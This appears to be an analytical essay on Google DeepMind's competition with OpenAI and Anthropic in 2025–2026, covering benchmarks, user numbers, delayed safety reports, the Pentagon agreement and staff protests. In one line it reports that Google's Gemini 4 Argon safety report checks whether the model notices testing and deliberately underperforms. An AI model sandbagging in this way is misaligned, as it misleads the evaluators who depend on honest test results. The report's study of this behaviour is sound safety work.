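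Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind employees in Britain had six-month non-compete clauses, and that some senior researchers had year-long ones. Google continued to pay them during that time, but they could not work for a competitor. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone at the laboratory contacted him in despair every week to ask how to get out of such terms. He had an interest in the matter, since Microsoft was hiring the same people. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

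British courts enforce non-compete clauses only if they are reasonable, but few employees want to test that in court. Courts in California, where the laboratory has its other main office, enforce almost none of them. A researcher in London could therefore have to wait a year before joining a competitor, while a colleague in Mountain View could move the next day. At Google's average pace, it would release two new main models in that year, and much of what the researcher knew would be out of date. Startups use non-competes too, but a company that mostly wants to hire from its rivals is better off without them.

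### Tighter rules on publication

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that certain papers had to wait six months. The embargo applied to work on generative AI that the laboratory considered strategically important.

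Some of the reported decisions had more to do with reputation than with trade secrets. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the laboratory held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding unfavourable comparisons makes the published record misleading. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its teams could still publish under the new policies. A person close to the laboratory also denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, saying it published them after notifying the affected developers.

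DeepMind had built its reputation on publishing. It produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to figures in Sifted, behind only Meta and the rest of Google. In 2021 it released the code for AlphaFold 2 and a free database of predicted protein structures, and more than two million researchers in 190 countries have since used the system. But DeepMind had become less open even before the new rules. It withheld the code for AlphaFold 3 when it described the system in *Nature* in May 2024, and released the program for academic use that November only after scientists protested.

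Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine a project like AlphaFold being released so readily under the new rules. The 2022 Chinchilla paper is a better example of the kind of work those rules put at risk. Many competitors followed its advice on training, so delaying it by six months would have helped Google a great deal.

The tighter rules made the laboratory more like its competitors, since OpenAI had already declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training method. But they also added layers of approval, which startups are supposed to avoid, and removed one of DeepMind's advantages in hiring, that researchers could use a company's resources and still publish almost like academics. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the original AlphaFold authors had moved to other work within a year, according to PYMNTS's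 *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

### Money, users and shares

The laboratory came to share some traits with a startup. Its staff worked with urgency, Hassabis could take a problem to Pichai on the day it arose, and it concentrated on a single main family of models. But it always had more than one product. Between 3 March and 15 April 2026, around the time of the Stebbings interview, Google's release notes list eight new models or model families, none of them a new flagship. They include small language models, a music generator, a video generator and a model for controlling robots.

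It also had no need to raise money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) contrasts it with OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and was testing advertisements. According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had once tried to separate DeepMind from Google and persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the split. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 was $175–185 billion, or the amount of Hoffman's pledge about every two days. As an independent startup, DeepMind would have had to raise outside money on OpenAI's scale.

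Google's existing business also made failure less damaging. About 750 million people a month used the Gemini app by the end of 2025, and Google could promote it through products that many of them already had. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it. A startup may have to close if its main product fails, whereas Google, another engineer said, usually responds with a large reorganisation that shifts compute and priorities.

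Employees felt the difference most directly in their shares. Alphabet's share price rose by about 65% in 2025, and the company was worth $3.9 trillion in February 2026. For its shares to increase tenfold from there, it would have to be worth more than the annual output of the United States. The valuation of Anthropic, which was still private, rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. New shares diluted the gain for Anthropic's early employees, but they still did far better than Alphabet's employees. Startup shares can also become worthless, a risk that Google's staff did not take.

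By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Employees told Nolan that engineers were hurrying to join them before the listings, hoping to become very rich. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one said. Google could ask its staff to work a startup's hours, but it could match a startup's potential gains only through bonuses. Those interviewed also cited frustration at falling behind as another reason people left. Shazeer had already made a fortune from the Character.AI deal when he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google had brought him back.

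## Gemini 3 and OpenAI's own code red

Shazeer's second stay at Google coincided with the company's best period since ChatGPT's launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on it. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. These months are the strongest evidence for Hassabis's claim that his laboratory returned to the frontier, although Google lost the lead again in 2026.

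### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a "thinking" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this method to the public six months earlier. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, attributed the model's improvement to better post-training and a better base model, the text predictor produced by the main training.

Gemini 3 Pro entered in first place on LMArena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in competitive chess. A model that scores d points more than another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. Google reported a score of 1470 for an updated 2.5 Pro in June, and Gemini 3 Pro started at 1501. With a 31-point lead, the newer model should win about 54% of contests between the two,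 a difference an ordinary user could easily fail to notice.

Google's lead was less secure on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 18.8% of them correctly in March, the best result for a model without tools such as web search. By May, Google DeepMind's own comparison showed OpenAI's o3 ahead, 20.3% to Gemini's 17.8%.

Gemini 3 Pro did much better. The laboratory published these scores in late 2025:

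| Test | What it measures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, without tools | 21.6% | 37.5% | 26.5% | 13.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Finding the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 4.9% | 31.1% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 86.4% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in open-source software | 59.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 77.2% |

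In Google DeepMind's comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also beat both rivals on most of the other tests. The main exception was programming, where Claude led on SWE-bench Verified by about five of the 500 problems.

Google chose which tests to report and which models to compare with its own. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had already scored 31.64% on Humanity's Last Exam, which put Google six points ahead of OpenAI, rather than the eleven it led GPT-5.1 by. But GPT-5 Pro cost about ten times as much per word of output as Gemini 3 Pro, so GPT-5.1 was a reasonable comparison. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reports that an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, three points above GPT-5.1 on its combined index. The firm found that Gemini 3 Pro led on five of ten tests but made up facts more often than its competitors.

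Gemini 3 Pro soon lost its lead on some tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro, and it scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 took back first place on many benchmarks. Google had still improved greatly since Bard, and for a few weeks its rivals had been trying to catch up with it.

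### Altman's memo

Altman sent his memo on Monday 1 December 2025. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote (The Information, quoted in Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025). He wanted the chatbot to become faster, more reliable and more personal (Associated Press, 2025). *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (MacRumors, 2025) adds image generation to the list. Altman set up daily calls for the people in charge of the improvements and encouraged staff to move between teams (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*).

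To make room for this, Altman put off work on Pulse, a personal assistant, as well as the company's advertising plans and the agents it was building to help users with shopping and health. According to the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), he also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

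His top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and he gave first place on LMArena as an example of what he wanted. The Journal's story, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, explains why this was risky. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, GPT-4o, on users' choices between pairs of answers. Early versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LMArena. Reliance on the same signals later contributed to the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. A high LMArena score, including Google's 1501, is therefore good evidence that people like a model's answers but much weaker evidence that the answers are right.

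Google was the main cause of the alarm but not the only one. Reporters have published only extracts of the memo, but according to MacRumors, Altman named Anthropic as well as Google. The week before the memo, he had warned staff of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", which Goldman links to Google's resurgence. But OpenAI's troubles began before Gemini 3. In October, its executives declared a "code orange", one step below red, and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

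The code red was also not OpenAI's first. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said it had declared them before when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one thing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Kahn and colleagues mention earlier ones over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude.

On 11 December, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared" (Keegan, *Altman*). He had reason to sound calm, as he was there to present a $1 billion investment from Disney. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that GPT-5.2, released the same day, had been in preparation for months, though the code red had brought it extra resources. According to the Journal, executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve the model. The code red therefore shows that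 OpenAI's leaders feared Google, which they had little cause to do in 2023, but not that many people had left ChatGPT for Gemini.

### Monthly and weekly users

Google said that the Gemini app had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and 650 million in October. The figure reached about 750 million by the end of the year. OpenAI said in the autumn that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The two companies' figures are close but not directly comparable, because Google counted monthly users and OpenAI counted weekly users.

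A monthly count includes everyone who used the service at least once that month, while a weekly count includes only those who used it that week. If a chatbot has 100 users in a four-week month, of whom 40 come every week and 60 come once, its monthly count is 100 but its average weekly count is 55, the 40 regulars plus a quarter of the others. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often people return.

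The published numbers still give a range for Gemini's weekly users. The app would have had about 190 million a week if each user had come in only one week of the month, and 750 million if all of them had come every week. Even the higher number is below ChatGPT's 800 million, so ChatGPT was still ahead, provided the companies count active users in roughly the same way. It could have had slightly more weekly users than Gemini or more than four times as many.

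Website visits allow a more direct comparison. ChatGPT had 5.844 billion visits in November 2025, more than four times Gemini's 1.351 billion, according to preliminary figures from the analytics company SimilarWeb cited by Kahn and colleagues. Gemini's visits rose 14.3% from October, while ChatGPT's fell from about six billion. November is a day shorter than October, which may account for much of that fall. The figures exclude phone apps, and one person can make many visits.

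Google was further behind among businesses. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the estimate.

### Explanations for the better models

Gemini 3's design offers some support for the merger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives changes in architecture as one reason for the improvement and describes the model as a sparse mixture of experts. Such a model has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each word or part of a word through only a few of them. This lets it store a great deal while making far fewer calculations per word than its size suggests. The card cites research on this design from both Google Brain and DeepMind, so the merged laboratory had specialists from each side. But that research was public, and the card also cites Mistral, a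 French startup that had built such a model without a merger.

Google's chips are a less convincing explanation for the turnaround. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro on Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, which Google designs itself. TPUs save Google much of the cost of buying from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, and let it design chips and models together. But Google had also trained LaMDA and PaLM on TPUs, so it already had this advantage when it was behind. TPUs cannot by themselves explain why it caught up, though newer chips, and more of them, may have helped.

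Alphabet's capital spending did rise, from about $32 billion in 2023 to $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, though part of this went on search, YouTube and cloud customers. Most of the 2025 money came too late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already leading in March of that year, so the earlier increases are more likely to explain its lead. Money alone was not enough, since Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 and its Llama 4 models still disappointed many developers that April.

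The faster pace that Hassabis stresses is visible mainly in distribution. Gemini 3 Pro was slow to arrive, but it was the first Gemini model that Google put into Search on release day, according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025).

OpenAI's mistakes partly explain Google's lead. Altman admitted that the company had mishandled the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Users disliked the new model's colder manner, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI may also have had a deeper problem with pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. Google said it had made gains in pre-training with Gemini 3, which surprised many in the industry who thought there was little room left for improvement at that stage. Kahn and colleagues reported rumours that several of OpenAI's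 large pre-training runs that year had produced nothing better than its existing models.

Altman partly confirmed this in August 2026. He told Time magazine that OpenAI had made missteps in product direction and "specifically on pretraining in research", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). He was explaining a year in which Anthropic had pulled ahead, so he may not have meant the same training runs. OpenAI's errors can explain why Google led, but they don't explain why Gemini's own score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 21.6% to 37.5%.

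Google could separate the effect of the merger from the effect of spending by publishing how much compute it used for each generation and tests of smaller models trained with and without the new design. If most of the gain remained at equal compute, better research would explain it, and the next step would be to find out whether the two former laboratories had produced that research together. The model card gives the type of chip but not how many Google used or for how long.

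### Explanations for the growth in users

The evidence on users is better because the growth can be dated. In August 2025 Google released Nano Banana, a model that makes and edits images from written instructions. It spread quickly on social media, and the Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that the app grew from 450 to 650 million monthly users between July and October, and Gemini 3 was not released until November. The app added about 100 million more users from October to the end of the year, the period that includes Gemini 3's release.

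Google had other ways to attract people in those months, including free subscriptions for students. By Kahn and colleagues' count, it also had nine products with more than a billion users each, and it could promote Gemini on every Android phone. The economist Ajay Agrawal told them that people were moving to Gemini partly because they found it "baked into everything". But Google already had most of that audience when Bard struggled, so distribution probably multiplied the effect of a popular product. The App Store ranking also shows that many people sought out the app on iPhones, where Google does not control what comes installed.

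Google has not published figures on what new users did first or how many still came back three months later. Those figures could settle much of this. If most users arrived to edit a photograph and then left, Nano Banana produced little more than a temporary rise in monthly users.

### Hassabis's explanation and the innovator's dilemma

In an interview that Fortune recorded at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put research first among the causes of Google's success, because "none of it matters if your models aren't best in class". He said Google then spent a year to eighteen months rebuilding its infrastructure so that new models could reach Search, YouTube and Chrome quickly. Marketing and distribution came after that. He called Nano Banana a big part of the year's success, and also credited "intensity and pace and focus" and a habit of making good decisions with "minimal drama".

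This account is fuller than the one he gave Stebbings in April, and it fits the evidence better because it allows for the role of distribution and a viral image model. It omits OpenAI's mistakes. When his interviewer suggested that Gemini 3 had caused OpenAI's code red, he did not address the suggestion.

He also agreed with Kevin Roose's suggestion that Google faced "a classic innovator's dilemma". In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen argued that well-run companies get into this position by making sensible decisions. They invest in what their best customers want and what earns the most, and neglect a worse or less profitable product until it has improved enough to take the customers away.

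Before ChatGPT, Google earned very roughly four and a half cents per search. Suppose a chatbot's answer to the same question earns one cent. Google then loses three and a half cents by offering the chatbot to a user who would have stayed with ordinary search, but gains one cent if the user would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT. On a single question, offering the chatbot makes Google more money only if more than 78% of users would otherwise leave. If Google waited until then, it would lose most of its business, including the future searches of the people who left. Hassabis made the same point when he said that "if we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will".

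*Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this philosophy as the reason for the 2023 merger, but in the interview itself Hassabis attributed the merger to a shortage of compute. The merger left Search under other executives, who had to risk Google's advertising income. They did so cautiously, adding AI answers to the results page while keeping the advertisements.

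Hassabis thought Google had handled the dilemma "pretty well", and said search was "more successful than ever". Google's search revenue grew by more than 10% in 2025. But ChatGPT carried no advertisements that year, so OpenAI was competing for Google's users and not yet for its advertisers. In his code red, Altman postponed advertising, among other projects, which gave Google a little more time.

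## Safety and ethics commitments under commercial pressure

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat rival models on several tests in March 2025, but Google released it without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safety results. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the American military use Gemini on classified networks, although it had once promised not to build AI for weapons. Critics blamed competition for both decisions, and Google partly agreed with them about the military one.

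### The missing model card

Google had promised three times to publish safety reports, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to report on every major public release more powerful than existing models. The reports were to cover dangerous capabilities, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial, or "red team", testing. In October 2023 it accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 governments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also require developers to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks.

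These promises were voluntary, and none set a deadline for the report on a particular model. Google relied on that in its defence. On 3 April 2025 Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said that Google had already run safety tests, wanted feedback from a limited release and would publish a model card with the production version. But the release was hardly limited. A few days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of the Gemini app's free users, hundreds of millions of people, to get it into more hands "asap", TIME reported.

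Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The six-page card left out the results of important safety tests, such as attempts to get instructions for biological weapons, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He thought Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to withhold the results until the full launch. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, concluding that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

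On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK published their open letter, which the former defence secretary Des Browne also signed. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and that Google could not escape its obligations by calling a publicly accessible model experimental. They asked for a timetable for future reports and a common-sense definition of deployment.

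Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But it also told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. This delay is more troubling than the late paperwork, because the institute's tests could not influence the decision to release the model.

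Competition probably hurried the release. Google did not publish a stable version until 17 June, twelve weeks after the experimental one. The model card came out between the two, so Google had in effect moved up the release without moving up the report.

Competition is a weaker explanation for the missing report. Google maintained that it had finished its safety tests before 25 March, in which case it could have published a summary that day with some extra staff time. If it had not finished them, waiting for a complete report would have delayed the launch. Competition would then be a good explanation, but Google's assurances would have been misleading.

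Other developers also fell short. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web, 22 days after releasing it, and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1. Kahn and Nolan reported that in April 2025 OpenAI also said it could relax its safety requirements if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model; Google made no similar statement about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

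### The reports on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, releasing it with a model card and a separate assessment of severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could make severe harm more likely, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings.

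Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. In biology and chemistry, outside testers found that it might save trained people time but gave novices little help and sometimes hindered them. The testers had used a similar but earlier version of the model. Google did not name them, so readers could not judge how qualified or independent they were.

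The parliamentarians' letter cannot have started this improvement, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google released that model and four weeks before the letter. The criticism in April and regulation may each have had some effect. Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer, which commits developers of the most capable models to give regulators a safety report. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

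Google's progress on safety reporting was uneven. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, it ran the severe-risk tests but published only a short summary, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. It was much more thorough with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. Google published its safety findings on 13 October, the day Kavukcuoglu opened the model to everyone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on independent testing for weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also examines whether the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

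Two weeks later, Google limited the initial release of a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity defenders while Google improved the safeguards, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Carbon had just taken first place on Artificial Analysis' index, so Google had a clear commercial reason to sell it widely at once.

Google was under at least as much competitive pressure in October 2026 as in March 2025, because its rivals had since overtaken it. It still published its report on time and limited access to its best model. Competition may have made Google more likely to neglect its promises in 2025, but it did not make that unavoidable.

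### From the 2014 sale to the end of the weapons pledge

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. Hassabis described these terms in interviews soon afterwards, but neither company published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how binding the military condition was or how long it was meant to last. The condition covered DeepMind's technology but not Google's, a distinction that meant little after the 2023 merger because both sides had built Gemini.

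In 2018, Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The principles still allowed other military work, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web.

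Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In a joint post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google Research wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out weapons. Hassabis told Time magazine that spring that the world had become more dangerous and that people could no longer assume democratic values would prevail.

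Google cited competition between countries as a reason for dropping the pledge. It also had a commercial reason, which Hassabis and Manyika did not mention. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. A pledge that most competitors did not share would have cost Google contracts without keeping AI out of weapons. That argument has some force, but it would justify abandoning almost any promise once a rival has broken a similar one.

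### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. The organisers soon counted more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes," they wrote in the letter, which Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted. Google confirmed the deal the next day. (Nolan's August account for Fortune puts the letter after the signing.)

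The agreement amended an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). It lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The parties added that the Pentagon "should not" use the system to spy on the American population at large, or to run autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human control.

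Legal experts doubted that this wording would prevent anything. "Should not" creates no clear duty, and the contract does not define "appropriate". The word "lawful" also limits little, because American agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers and could use AI to combine it into detailed profiles of citizens. Google also cannot monitor for abuse, because classified networks are cut off from the public internet and the company cannot see what users ask. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that if Gemini's safeguards blocked a lawful use, Google would have to remove them. He thought OpenAI's agreement gave a firmer guarantee against some domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the agreement. Both assessments appear in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

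OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already signed similar agreements, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted comparable terms. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Google's $200 million contract is too small to explain its decision, since it equals about ten hours of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Google had more to gain from future work, as the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 fiscal year alone. Google had also just seen how the government treated a company that refused. Because several rivals had agreed, the Pentagon could have managed without Gemini, so refusing would have put Google at a disadvantage and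 been less useful to anyone else.

But Google still had a choice. It could afford to lose the contract much more easily than Anthropic could, and Anthropic's models were ahead of Google's by August despite the Pentagon's order. Two months earlier, in February, Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million military contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Google was still willing to refuse a project designed for weapons, but not general access to Gemini, even though the military can use that access for planning, intelligence and perhaps choosing targets.

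### Staff protest and the London union

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to do so. According to The Next Web, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in Britain who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that management had mostly encouraged employees to trust it to sign good contracts. An unnamed researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally.

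Alex Turner, a research scientist who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon agreement and tried to win over Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. After the signing, he publicly objected that Google could not veto uses of Gemini and had promised to change its safety filters at the government's request, which he called "shameful". He resigned in June and said the deal had prompted him to leave, according to Nolan. Staff who reportedly advised against launching Bard in 2023 had also failed to change the company's decision.

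Google's employees had more success in 2018, when several thousand protested. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened tech workers and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2026 letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures.

Some London staff began a union campaign in May 2026. Their complaints went back to the removal of the weapons pledge and to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google and Amazon had won in 2021. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides also disagreed about which employees the union should represent.

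On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot on union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says that about 1,000 staff are eligible. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said that management had treated the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that Google had also agreed, after a change in the law, to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices.

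*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon and put the number of employees at 1,200. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Winning the ballot would not secure that right, because when the committee orders recognition, British law obliges the employer to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays. Talks on anything else would need Google's agreement.

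### Hassabis's case for regulation

In a conversation at Stanford University in May 2026, Hassabis said that he had worried about a race between developers for 10 or 15 years and that rivalry between the United States and China had made it a "double race" (McDowell, 2026). He said developers were caught in a prisoners' dilemma that could lead to a "race to the bottom", because a company that takes more time over safety loses ground to one that does not.

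Made-up numbers can illustrate the prisoners' dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose that two laboratories can each either test a model thoroughly or rush it out. If both test, each gains 3 points, and if both rush, each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever its rival does, a laboratory gains one more point by rushing than by testing. Both therefore rush and get 1 point each, although each would have gained 3 if both had tested. If a regulator imposes a 2-point fine for rushing, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

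Hassabis thinks voluntary caution is not enough and wants governments involved. He told an audience at Stanford that ordinary regulation would be too slow, since rules written two years earlier would be out of date. He wanted "smart regulation" that was light and quick to adapt, with advice from the leading laboratories because they see new developments first. He said he would present more detailed ideas later in the year. In early 2025 he had proposed international coordination through a joint research centre like CERN, a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor dangerous projects, and a wider organisation like the United Nations to decide how countries use the technology.

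His diagnosis is convincing, but if the leading laboratories advise on the rules, they can steer regulation away from whatever would slow them down most. Google's lobbying shows that this danger is real. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill. Hassabis can want regulation in general while his employer opposes a particular law, but a company can find faults in any law that is proposed.

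### The argument for staying at the frontier

Hassabis says he never wanted the commercial AI race and would have kept the technology in the laboratory for longer, but he ran one of the fastest competitors. At a book launch in London in April 2026, he said that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" was "much more important" than the commercial race, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Forget the chatbot wars*. At Stanford, he said that he had been "building influence" for years to help with this.

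These remarks suggest an argument, accepted by many people at the leading laboratories, that somebody will build AGI whether or not a cautious developer takes part. Governments and competitors listen mainly to companies with the best models, and researchers need those models to discover how advanced systems fail. A cautious developer that drops out therefore loses its influence and leaves the decisions to less careful people. Gemini 4 Carbon is a small example in favour of this argument, since Google could restrict access to a powerful model only because it had built one.

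Every competitor can justify its work by saying that somebody will build AGI anyway, but that is true partly because so many capable people act on it. OpenAI's founders started their company partly because they did not trust Google with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Each new laboratory gave the existing ones another reason to hurry.

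Influence is also of little use if a company never risks it. Google had the leading model in November 2025 and was one of the Pentagon's most important potential suppliers in April 2026. If it had joined Anthropic in refusing, the Pentagon would have had fewer good alternatives and perhaps a reason to accept firmer limits. OpenAI had already faced a customer boycott over its agreement, and Altman had promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google instead accepted terms that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, judged "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Nobody knows whether a joint refusal would have worked, but a cautious company is supposed to want influence for opportunities like this one.

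A developer could meet the objection by stating in advance when it would accept falling behind. Google's Frontier Safety Framework partly does this by tying certain capabilities to extra safeguards. But in the second version, the company wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind dates that version to 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped its weapons pledge. If all developers attach the same condition, each can wait for the others to go first.

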